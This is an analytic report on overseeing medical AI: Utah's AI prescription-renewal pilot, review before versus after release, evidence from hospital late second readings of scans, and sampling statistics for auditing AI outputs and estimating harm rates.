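The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) deals more fully with the medical argument over whether the AI should have to see a patient's full health record. The pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. It also doesn't show a new pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking a common type of antidepressant. A physician who reviews the renewal late will lack the same information unless the company obtains the record, so more reviewing can't fully make up for what is missing.

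In its defence, the office argues that ordinary practice is often no better. Clinicians covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little review of each one, and telehealth doctors renew medicines for people they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of most non-controlled medicines without the prescriber's authorisation, either for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. If these practices are the alternative, the board is comparing the AI with a standard of care that many patients don't receive.

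The office admits that the comparison has limits, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. It also accepts that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It still concludes that the remaining risk is modest, partly because the list of medicines leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is the weakest part of the memorandum, because the same document gives metformin and statins as examples of medicines for which laboratory values are relevant, and both are on the list.

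Requiring the full record would also create a problem for patients without a primary care provider, who may have no accessible record to retrieve. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah are in this group. The office therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their record or accept a free telehealth appointment, and would note the reason if they declined.

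For the riskiest medicines, the office moved further towards the board's position. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the AI would ask patients about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like bleed in the brain, recent or planned procedures, and newly started aspirin or similar painkillers. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also get only a 30-day supply at first and have to see a physician around day 90. Perrone later reported that the state had removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats. Fierce Healthcare reported that the office and the board had set up a joint working group.

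The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board in June that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't, on its own, establish that the AI is safe to work independently. It said evaluators should also look for important problems that the AI misses and for worse results in disadvantaged groups. The college wants the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe. The state's third-party evaluation meets part of this demand if the evaluators examine what happened to patients and don't just recalculate the agreement rate.

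Accountability is also a concern. Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, and the slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but it protects a physician from certain professional discipline if their only role was as the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised. That is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but once physicians stop approving renewals, patients can no longer assume that the physician named on a prescription has read it.

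### Reading therapy messages after they are sent

The retrospective phase in Utah has not yet produced results, but clinicians used late review on a live chatbot in the Therabot trial. Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them, which led them to intervene 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

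In the safety cases, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, the danger often came from the user's condition rather than the chatbot's reply. Holding back the reply until a clinician approved it would not have removed that danger, and might have left a distressed person without a reply. A late reviewer can add something the chatbot can't, such as a phone call from a person. The 13 corrections addressed the AI's mistakes more directly. Someone who has read unsuitable medical advice may not have followed it yet, so a correction from the research team can still change what they do.

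How much harm the staff prevented depends on how soon they acted, and a count of interventions doesn't measure that. A service that made 15 contacts within an hour would be a very different safety system from one that made them the next afternoon. Any service that copies the design should record, for every intervention, when the user or the chatbot sent the worrying message and when staff reached the user.

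The trial also can't separate the benefit of the review from the benefit of the chatbot, because people on the waiting list had neither. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, so the combination of chatbot and late review helped. To measure the effect of late review, a trial would need a comparison group whose chatbot messages staff approved before sending, or one whose messages nobody read. Leaving messages unread would be hard to justify ethically. The trial does show that the chatbot sometimes needed correction even under supervision, which is a reason for caution about similar services where no staff read the messages.

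### Is approval before release safer?

Reviewing AI advice before release protects patients from the mistakes that reviewers catch, which is the usual argument for doing it. How many they catch is an empirical question, and the number can be discouragingly low.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much and accept errors one might have noticed when doing the work oneself. The American College of Physicians raises it as a concern about AI in prescribing. It is a particular threat to review before release, which relies on the physician to stop the error.

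In a small simulation described in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave practising primary care doctors patients' messages with AI-drafted replies, some of which contained errors. No reply would go out until the doctor sent it, so each doctor was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The doctors still missed most of the errors and sent many of the faulty drafts unchanged. No real patient was at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. On the other hand, knowing they were in a study may have made them more careful, and a doctor with a full inbox at the end of a clinic has less time to think.

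The same bias could inflate the agreement rate in Utah, where physicians judged recommendations the AI had already made and may sometimes have deferred to them. Doctronic or the state could test this cheaply by giving physicians some of the patient histories without the AI's recommendation and seeing whether the agreement rate falls, or by mixing in a few renewals that experts know to be wrong and counting how many the physicians stop.

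Google's g-AMIE study had more encouraging results for approval before release. Vedadi and colleagues ran simulated text consultations in 60 scenarios, comparing the chatbot with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians. The chatbot and both groups had to leave all individual advice to a supervising physician. The chatbot took better histories and drafted better plans than either group, and the decisions at the end of the whole process were also better.

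Part of the reason may be that the supervising physician saw a summary of the case together with the proposed diagnosis and plan, on a screen built for the purpose, and could rewrite the draft. That gives a careful reader more to work with than a polished reply that needs only a click. But the clinicians in the comparison groups had to follow an unfamiliar workflow designed for an AI, so they probably did worse in the study than they would in an ordinary consultation. The study also compared drafts from different sources, all reviewed before release, so it can't show whether the same physicians would have protected patients less by reading the plans afterwards.

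None of these studies randomly assigned outputs to review before or after release, so the comparison has to rest partly on reasoning from the formula for harm averted. Approval before release avoids the losses from delay and from patients who don't answer the phone, so when both reviewers are equally good at spotting errors, it prevents at least as much harm from the errors themselves.

Reviewers who check advice before the patient has it and those who check it afterwards may not be equally good at recognising errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hurried physician who must approve every output recognises 40% of the errors. A colleague reads the same outputs 12 hours later and, after finding an error, prevents 90% of the harm that can still be prevented. If the preventable harm halves every 30 days, the colleague prevents more harm overall by recognising more than about 45% of the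 errors. If it halves every two hours, the colleague would prevent only 1.4% of the harm even by recognising every error, compared with the physician's 40%.

A late reviewer could plausibly gain those few percentage points when the harm is slow. No patient is waiting for the answer, so the reviewer can spend longer on a difficult case, and may by then have a laboratory result or the rest of the conversation. But late reviewers can still have automation bias. They read the same confidently worded recommendation, and disagreeing with it now means an awkward phone call instead of a quick edit. They may also assume that an output must have been good enough if it has already gone out.

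Requiring approval before a renewal makes every patient wait. If 2% of renewals are wrong, 49 patients with a correct renewal wait for each patient whom the check could protect. The wait does no harm to someone who asks a week before their tablets run out, but someone who has already run out may miss doses of a medicine they need. The Utah office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, but he includes patients who can't afford the medicine, and a faster renewal wouldn't help them. Having a physician approve requests within an hour would remove most of the delay and keep the protection, so the case for late review is strongest where a service can't find the staff to do that.

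A service can also check some outputs before release and others afterward. Doctronic's referrals already work as selective approval before release, and the blood thinner questions would extend that approval to cases where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm. For renewals of a long-standing allergy tablet, a check the next day should protect patients nearly as well with less burden on them. The choice between the two should depend on how quickly a wrong renewal could cause serious harm and what information the AI lacks, as well as how often physicians have agreed with it so far.

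A service that chooses late review can limit in advance the harm from a missed error. For blood thinners, the Utah office proposed limiting the first supply to 30 days. Even if the reviewer misses a wrong renewal, the patient then gets at most 30 days of the wrong medicine, instead of 90, before someone has to consider the prescription again.

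## What have late second readings in hospitals caught?

Hospitals used late review long before chatbots existed. When a patient comes in at night with a severe headache, a trainee radiologist often reads the scan, an emergency doctor acts on that reading, and a specialist reads the same scan the next morning. Bruno, Duncan and colleagues, in *Overnight resident versus 24-hour attending radiologist coverage in academic medical centers*, describe this as the traditional arrangement at teaching hospitals, though some now keep a specialist on duty around the clock.

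Late second reading in hospitals resembles phase two of Utah's prescription plan, in which a physician checks every decision after it has taken effect. Unlike the Utah plan, it already has published results on hundreds of thousands of cases.

### What the morning reader finds

*Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment* (Weinberg, Richter and colleagues, 2015) covers 416,413 examinations that 93 trainees reported in just over four years. Specialists scored 135,902 of the reports and found a major discrepancy (a serious disagreement with the trainee) in 1.7% of them. The rate ranged from 0.6% for ultrasound to 3.7% for MRI, so a hospital's overall rate depends partly on which scans its doctors order at night.

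Many disagreements do not change the patient's care. *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting* traced 1,482 of them and found that 661 (44.6%) did, or 0.62% of all scans. The most common change was a further scan, but 50 cases led to surgery or another procedure.

Harm to patients was rarer than discrepancies between readings. Ruchman, Jaeger and colleagues (2007), in *Preliminary Radiology Resident Interpretations Versus Final Attending Radiologist Interpretations*, reviewed 11,908 after-hours examinations and found major discrepancies in 2.6%, or about 310. They rated the effect on the patient as somewhat negative in 6.9% of cases and significantly negative in 0.3%. These percentages probably refer to the 310 discrepant cases, which would mean that about 22 patients were worse off, or one for every 540 examinations.

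Ruchman and colleagues conclude that relying on trainees' readings doesn't harm the quality of care. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because these patients had a trainee's reading at night and a specialist's correction in the morning. Nobody knows how many of the other 288 or so would have been harmed without the correction.

In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) compared trainees' reports on 993 overnight CT and MRI scans in Nottingham with consultants' reports the next morning. Consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the trainees' reports, and 5.6% had errors serious enough that they could have changed treatment. Two years later, the affected patients' records showed no documented harm. Dean and colleagues suggest that timely correction may be the reason, but their study had no uncorrected group for comparison.

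In four out of five serious errors, the trainee hadn't mentioned the finding. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence of a report is true would miss such errors. That reviewer would also miss the omission when a chatbot gives accurate advice about ibuprofen but never asks what else the user takes.

All of these studies treat the specialist as correct, but specialists can be wrong. Huhtanen's *Correction* to a study of 1,006 X-rays reports no significant difference between specialists and trainees in how often they made errors. If both readers miss the same tumour, the case doesn't count as a discrepancy.

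### When the patient has already gone home

Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, asked emergency doctors in Toronto to log every corrected reading they considered clinically significant. The doctors logged 28 in six months. Half of the corrections came within 4.8 hours of the first reading, but 19 of the 28 patients had already left. The doctors reached all the patients by phone. Six of the 28 needed surgical care. The doctors thought the error had made three patients sicker but had done none of them lasting harm. These were only the cases that busy doctors remembered to log, so the true number was probably higher.

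Other hospitals have found patients harder to reach. Diagnostic Imaging's *Rates of Critical Discrepancies for On-call Resident Radiologists* reports that in a St Louis review, 502 patients had gone home before anyone noticed the discrepancy. Among those with less urgent findings, 8% were lost to follow-up, even though the radiologists sent registered letters when other methods failed. UCSF Radiology's *New Clinical Program* explains that about 16% of patients at one San Francisco hospital have no stable housing, which makes them hard to call back. The hospital put specialists on the evening shift and cut the average wait for a final reading from 30 hours to just over two.

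*Overnight attending radiologist coverage decreases imaging-related emergency department recalls* (2021) compared recalls before and after specialists began issuing final reports overnight. In the two years before the change, 54 and 61 emergency patients had to come back because of their overnight scans. After the change, seven did in a year, out of a slightly larger number of patients. The study counted return visits rather than injuries, so it is better evidence that early reading reduces return visits than that it protects patients' health.

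### Results that nobody reads

Some patients leave the hospital before their test results come back. *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (2005) followed 2,644 patients discharged from two teaching hospitals. Of these, 1,095 (41%) had a total of 2,033 results pending. A physician reviewer judged 191 of the results (9.4%) potentially actionable, meaning they might warrant a change in the patient's care.

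The researchers then asked the patients' doctors about 155 of these results and received 105 replies. In 65 of the 105 cases, the doctor hadn't known about the result. The doctors agreed that 24 of the 65 required action and that eight were urgent. They may have disagreed about the other 41 because they knew the patients better than the reviewer did, or because they didn't want to admit an oversight. The researchers couldn't determine whether the missed results harmed anyone.

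Electronic inboxes haven't solved this problem. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child who went home while a urine culture was pending. The culture grew large numbers of bacteria, but nobody followed it up. Several days later the child returned with a severe infection and needed intensive care, but recovered fully. Doctors at that hospital took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as done, and department averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days.

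Sometimes the second reading goes unread. *The additional value of radiology reports in the follow-up of extremity fractures* explains that surgeons checking a healing bone look at the X-ray themselves and decide on treatment during the visit. The radiologist's report arrives later, and the surgeon doesn't read it. In the formula for harm averted, the effect of the intervention is then zero, however good the report is.

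### A trial of late warnings

The best evidence that late review can change patients' care comes from a randomised trial that Murphy and colleagues published in 2015. Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016) report in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* that the trial randomly divided 72 primary care clinicians into two equal groups. Software then searched the records of their roughly 118,400 patients for signs of possible lung, bowel or prostate cancer that nobody seemed to have followed up. Healthcare Innovation's *Research* lists the warning signs as blood in the stool, iron-deficiency anaemia, a raised level of the prostate marker PSA, and suspicious images.

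The software flagged 1,256 patients. Reviewers read their records and confirmed that 749 needed follow-up, a positive predictive value of about 60%. After the trial excluded 16 patients whose clinicians had left, 369 remained in the intervention group and 364 in the control group. The reviewers emailed each intervention patient's clinician. If nothing had happened after a week, they phoned up to three times, and if they couldn't reach anyone, they told the clinic's director. Control patients received usual care.

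With the warnings, half of the patients with signs of bowel cancer had been evaluated within 104 days, compared with 200 days under usual care. For prostate cancer, 40% of patients had been evaluated within 144 days, compared with 192 days under usual care. The lung cancer group had only 19 patients, too few to show a reliable difference. By the final check, seven months after the original warning sign, 73.4% of the intervention group and 52.2% of the control group had received follow-up. That difference amounts to one additional follow-up for about every five patients whose clinicians the reviewers contacted.

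Most of the response came after the phone calls.

| Step | Cases | Followed up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the clinician | 369 | 41 | 11.1% |
| Phone calls, from a week later | 328 | 225 | 68.6% |
| Message to the clinic director | 11 | 5 | 45.5% |

The trial didn't randomise the method of contact, so some clinicians might have acted in the second week without a call. Even so, a service that sends only an email shouldn't assume it has dealt with the problem. Calling a nurse worked as well as calling the clinician, but in 92 cases the reviewers reached one of them by phone and still saw no follow-up.

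The method suited cancer because the harm from a missed warning sign usually builds up over months. Software can't detect an overdue test until it is overdue, so this kind of review always starts late. With a harm half-life of one year, a figure invented for illustration, waiting a week for a reply to the email would lose only about 1.3% of the remaining benefit. For sepsis, which can kill within a day, the same wait would make the warning useless. It also helped that the patient's record showed both the warning sign and the missing follow-up, so software could find them.

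Doctors in the trial diagnosed 13 cancers in the intervention group and 10 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the warnings saved lives. It also didn't measure the software's sensitivity, because the reviewers read only the records the software had flagged.

### When AI does the second reading

In recent studies, AI, rather than a specialist, has reread scans that radiologists had already reported. This reverses the usual roles in AI oversight, but the question is still how many false alarms people must check for each real error. Topff describes an early test in which AI reread 25,104 reported chest X-rays and found clinically relevant misses in 0.1%, or about 25. A radiologist had to sort these from many irrelevant disagreements.

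*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) tested the algorithms on 3,902 examinations for bleeding in the brain. They found 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist had already caught 16 of these, leaving eight that only the AI caught. At least one reader or algorithm suspected a bleed in 385 examinations, and a further review found no bleed in 209 of them. That is 26 negative examinations for each bleed that only the AI caught, although many of the AI's false alarms were easy to dismiss. A hospital that bought one algorithm instead of three would have fewer false alarms but might also catch fewer missed bleeds.

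Catching a missed finding doesn't always help the patient. *Worthwhile or Not?*, a 2025 study of routine head MRIs, used AI to look for aneurysms, weak spots in an artery that can burst. The original reports had left out 67 of 71 possible aneurysms, and the software found 63 of those 67. Expert readers considered 14 of the 63 certain, 15 likely and 34 unlikely. Most were only 2 to 4 mm wide. Some of these patients might benefit from knowing, but others would get years of scans and worry about something that would never have hurt them.

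The case for late AI reading is stronger when the finding is clearly dangerous. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that software detected cancer in the spines of 37 patients before their clinical reports mentioned it. A radiologist who looked again could see 25 of these lesions unaided but not the other 12. The researchers excluded another 163 flagged cases from this analysis for reasons set in advance, so we can't tell from the 37 how often an alarm would be right in practice. The study was retrospective, so none of the patients received earlier treatment because of it.

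Checking disagreements can take a lot of work. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reported in 2026 that experts in the LungIMPACT trial reviewed 26,505 disagreements between the AI and the person who reported the X-ray, equivalent to 28.4% of all the X-rays in the trial. Some patients turned out to have cancer after the reporter had dismissed the AI's finding, but the researchers knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error.

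AI can also help at the first reading, leaving less for the late reviewer to correct. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (2026) counted how many night-shift patients a hospital had to recall before and after its orthopaedic doctors got an AI tool. Recalls fell from 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%) to 27 of 14,842 (0.18%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because recalls are so rare, it would take a much larger study to prove that a tool prevented a fifth of them.

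### Judging a decision when the ending is known

Late reviewers often know how the case turned out, which can distort their judgement. They may see the outcome as more predictable than it was (hindsight bias), or judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person could have known (outcome bias).

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

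Reviewers can't avoid this bias simply by deciding to be fair. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people let outcomes influence their ratings of decisions even when they believed they shouldn't. Medical experience doesn't eliminate the bias either. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a 2023 experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors gave the same diagnostic decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or less meant insufficient performance, so a bad outcome alone brought the average score close to a fail.

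McNutt, Abrams and Hasler (2005), in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, recommend that an independent panel judge the process of care against the evidence available at the time, without knowing the outcome. In one of their examples, a radiologist read his own chest X-ray as pneumonia and later died of a heart attack with fluid in the lungs. Colleagues who knew how he died saw signs of the fluid on the same X-ray. McNutt et al. argue that the case doesn't prove an error, because radiologists often disagree about such images even when they don't know the outcome.

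Blinding has drawbacks. Someone has to remove the outcome from each record, and the panel can't include anyone who already knows the case. Reviewers also can't see the later information that reveals some errors, such as the triage system's. And a reviewer who is trying to help the patient needs to know how the patient is now. A service could reduce the conflict between blinding and the need for later information by having the reviewer record a judgement of the AI's answer before opening the rest of the file.

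Reviewers who reread the night's cases at 8 am have less need for blinding, because nobody knows yet how those cases will end. The same is true of routine rereading. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes an example from England, where a random 5% of negative scans are reread. The risk of hindsight bias is greatest when a complaint or a death prompts the review, as often happens with chatbots. A reviewer who reads a conversation after the user's suicide will probably find the warning signs more obvious than they would have seemed the day before the death.

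### What carries over to AI outputs

Much of the hospital experience should apply to AI services, but hospitals have some advantages that most of these services lack.

In the cancer trial, the software flagged about 1.1% of patients over 15 months, few enough that a small team could read every flagged record. If software flagged the same share of the 40 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each day, reviewers would have about 424,000 cases a day. At ten minutes each, those cases would take about 8,800 eight-hour shifts a day.

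Hospitals also benefit from readers who make different mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a 2025 study of about 1,100 brain bleeds, found that radiologists missed 12 and AI missed 45, but they never missed the same one. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss about one bleed in 2,200, so having no shared misses in this study is roughly what we would expect. Two radiologists' errors may be more closely related. In the 2026 comparison of three algorithms, the second radiologist missed eight of the 24 bleeds that the first had missed. If their errors were unrelated and the second radiologist missed bleeds at the first's rate of roughly 14%, the second would have missed about three of them.

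A service that uses one language model to check another may lose this benefit, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. When they do, adding more such checks achieves little. A human reviewer is more likely to make different mistakes, unless they defer to the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), human second readers detected 90.7% of cancers when a radiologist had read the images first and 85.2% when AI had. The AI's first readings were about as sensitive as the radiologists' but raised more false alarms, which may have made the second readers too ready to dismiss its warnings.

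The other advantage is having a treating clinician to contact. The reviewers in the cancer trial could phone someone who knew the patient and had the authority to order a test. Doctronic's reviewers can do something similar through the company's own doctors and the pharmacy. A reviewer at a general chatbot company can usually contact only the user, who has no professional duty to respond, and may have only an email address.

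Friedman and colleagues recommend that emergency doctors check a patient's phone number before discharge and warn patients who leave after hours that someone may call within 24 to 36 hours. A health chatbot could likewise ask for a phone number before it answers a question about mixing medicines.

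## How many outputs must be read, and how should they be chosen?

A large AI service has to decide how many outputs its reviewers will read and how to pick them, unlike a hospital where a specialist rereads every overnight scan. A random sample can show how often the system fails, but it usually has to be much larger than people expect.

### The chance of finding a single error

Call the share of harmful outputs p and the reviewer's sensitivity s. A randomly drawn output is harmful with probability p, and the reviewer then recognises the harm with probability s. Each reading therefore finds a harmful output with probability ps and finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. If the draws are independent, all n readings find nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n, which leaves

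Chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful answers they read, reading 100 random answers gives them about an 8% chance of finding at least one harmful answer. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to 55%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,750.

At a given error rate, reading 1,000 outputs gives about the same chance of finding an error whether the service produced 20,000 or 20 million. A rule that sets a percentage, like the 5–10% in the last phase of Utah's prescription plan, is therefore a weak check on a small service and a much stronger one on a large service. If a service issued 1,000 renewals a month, its reviewers would read 50 to 100 of them. With an error rate of one in 1,000, they could easily go a year without finding an error.

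### What a clean sample rules out

Reviewers who read n outputs and find no harm can't conclude that the harm rate is zero, because a lucky draw can miss every harmful output. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce such luck only 5% of the time. For reviewers who recognise every error they see, that means

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

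p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no harm in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. After 250 cases with no harm found, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.3%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 300 harmful ones. Utah's first two phases happen to cover 250 and 1,000 patients. If reviewers catch only a share s of the harmful cases, the limit becomes 3/(ns), so it doubles when they miss half.

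| Harm rate to rule out | Clean readings needed if reviewers recognise every error | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

At ten minutes each, 30,000 readings would take 5,000 hours. Even then, the rule accounts only for random sampling error. The first 250 patients of a new service aren't a random sample of later patients, who may be older or take more medicines.

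### Random reading and flagged reading

In an invented example, a service issues 20,000 renewals, of which ten contain a serious error. Reviewers read a random 5%, or 1,000 renewals, and recognise every error they see. Each error has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the probability that all ten escape is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the chance that reviewers find at least one is about 40%. This is a poor result for the patients, because the review misses an average of 9.5 of the ten errors and the patients affected by those errors get no help.

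If software instead picks the 1,000 renewals and its selection includes six of the ten errors, the same amount of reading lets reviewers reach six patients, twelve times as many as before.

Managers will be misled if they use the flagged cases to judge the system. Six errors in 1,000 flagged renewals is a rate of 0.6%, twelve times the true rate of 0.05%. Six is also too low a total, because four more patients have a bad prescription, which managers can't learn from the flagged cases. If the software gets worse next month and flags only three of ten errors, the number of known errors will halve, and the service will appear to be getting safer.

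### Estimating what the flag missed

Reviewers can estimate how many errors a flag missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers read all 500 and find 40 harmful ones. They also read a random 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475 outputs, and find two harmful ones. Since they read one in 20, they estimate that about 40 of the 9,500 are harmful.

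| | Outputs | Read | Harmful outputs found | Weight | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 975 | 42 | | 80 |

The estimate is 80 harmful outputs, or 0.8%, of which the flag caught half. Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 4.3% (42 harmful outputs in 975 readings).

An estimate based on two harmful outputs is very rough, though. The 95% confidence interval for the number of harmful outputs in the unflagged group runs from about 5 to about 140, so the flag's sensitivity could be from roughly 22% to 89%. Halving that uncertainty would require reading about four times as many outputs.

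When errors are rarer, reading enough outputs to find them becomes impractical. In the renewal example, there were four errors among 19,000 unflagged renewals, and reviewers would have to read about 10,000 of those renewals to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. For errors this rare, a service will learn more by giving the software cases with known errors and counting how many it flags.

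### Reading more where the answer is less certain

Reading flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates is a simple form of stratified sampling. The reviewer divides the outputs into groups, or strata, samples each at its own rate and weights the results by group size. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, an assessment that Google commissioned, Barnett (2021) explains the benefit with an imaginary poll of 200 people about a policy that 9.5% of the population supports. Support is 5% in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population and 50% among the rest.

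A simple random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. If exactly 20 of the 200 interviews are with people from the divided group, the margin falls to 3.6 points, and if 40 are, it falls to 3.4. Extra interviews in the divided group help because opinion there is hard to predict, while a few interviews are enough to learn what a nearly unanimous group thinks.

The estimate is most precise when each group's share of the reading is proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's harm rate. In the example of 10,000 outputs, this formula would assign about 175 of the 975 readings to flagged outputs and 800 to unflagged ones. Reviewers would then leave about 325 flagged outputs unread, about 26 of them harmful. A service that wants both to measure the harm rate and to find the people affected should therefore set aside separate readings for each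 aim.

YouTube uses stratified sampling to estimate how often people watch videos that break its rules. Software gives each video a risk score, and YouTube divides the views into four groups by score and a fifth for videos without one. In Barnett's hypothetical day of 4,000 sampled views, the safest group accounts for 80% of all views but only 52.5% of the sample, while the riskiest accounts for 1% of views and 6.4% of the sample. If the true rate is 0.2%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise.

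Using more groups adds little precision. When Barnett split the four scored groups into eight, the standard deviation fell by only 4%. He approved of YouTube's method, but he didn't have access to the underlying data or assess the reviewers' quality.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples posts without grouping them. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, and the system divides each result by that chance to estimate prevalence. The sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one drawn by views alone.

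Favouring risky posts too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power to favour risky posts even more. Violations then made up 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few posts with a tiny chance of selection got into the sample, and their very large weights dominated the result.

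### Counting views instead of posts

Both companies measure prevalence by views, because a violation that nobody sees does little harm. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that stayed up for more than a day but got only 100 views with one that reached thousands of people in the few hours before it was removed. Facebook (2019) likened its prevalence metric to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

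YouTube reported that 0.16–0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that violated its policies. Google (2022) put the rate at 0.10–0.11% for July to September 2022. A change in this rate doesn't always mean that users saw more or less harm. YouTube attributes a slight increase in 2025 to stricter rules on gambling content. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the sample. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figures were too low.

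Low percentages can also mislead readers about scale. Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* likens Meta's measure to giving the height of Mount Everest in light-years. The institute's chief executive, Andre Oboler, calculates that Facebook users see 500,000 to 600,000 pieces of hate speech per 100,000 users each year, or five or six per person. This is a fair objection to how companies present prevalence, but the percentage is still useful for tracking change, and anyone who knows the total number of views can convert it into a count.

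The choice of denominator matters just as much for mistaken removals. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in one quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that around 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake. Both figures can be right because most content never faces removal, but the second matters more to someone whose post was removed.

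Most chatbot answers have one reader, so counting answers gives about the same result as counting views. The two counts differ when a service shows one AI-written answer to many people. For prescriptions, the nearest equivalent to a view might be a day's supply, which would give a wrong 90-day renewal three times the weight of a wrong 30-day one.

### Checking the reviewers

All of these estimates depend on reviewers recognising harm. YouTube acknowledges that its published confidence intervals don't account for the quality of its reviewers. A larger sample won't correct for mistakes that a reviewer makes repeatedly, so a service also has to measure how accurate its reviewers are.

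Two people can read the same output. If each recognises 80% of harmful outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But if each also wrongly marks 5% of harmless outputs, together they will wrongly mark almost 10%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a compromise for checking whether removals were correct, in which two people may label the same item and a third decides if they disagree. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three would recognise about 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly mark fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

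Real reviewers' mistakes are often related, as the radiologists' shared misses suggest. Dobi and colleagues compared a majority vote of three trained reviewers with a single reviewer, using specialists' labels as the standard. The vote raised sensitivity by about three percentage points and lowered the false alarm rate by one to two points. The improvement is useful but takes three times the work, and a service with few reviewers might learn more by reviewing three times as many outputs once each. It could still have two reviewers read a small random share of the outputs to see how often they disagree.

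Raw agreement looks deceptively high when harm is rare. Let two reviewers read the same 1,000 outputs and each mark 20 as harmful, with only ten in common. They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%. But two people who each marked 20 outputs at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

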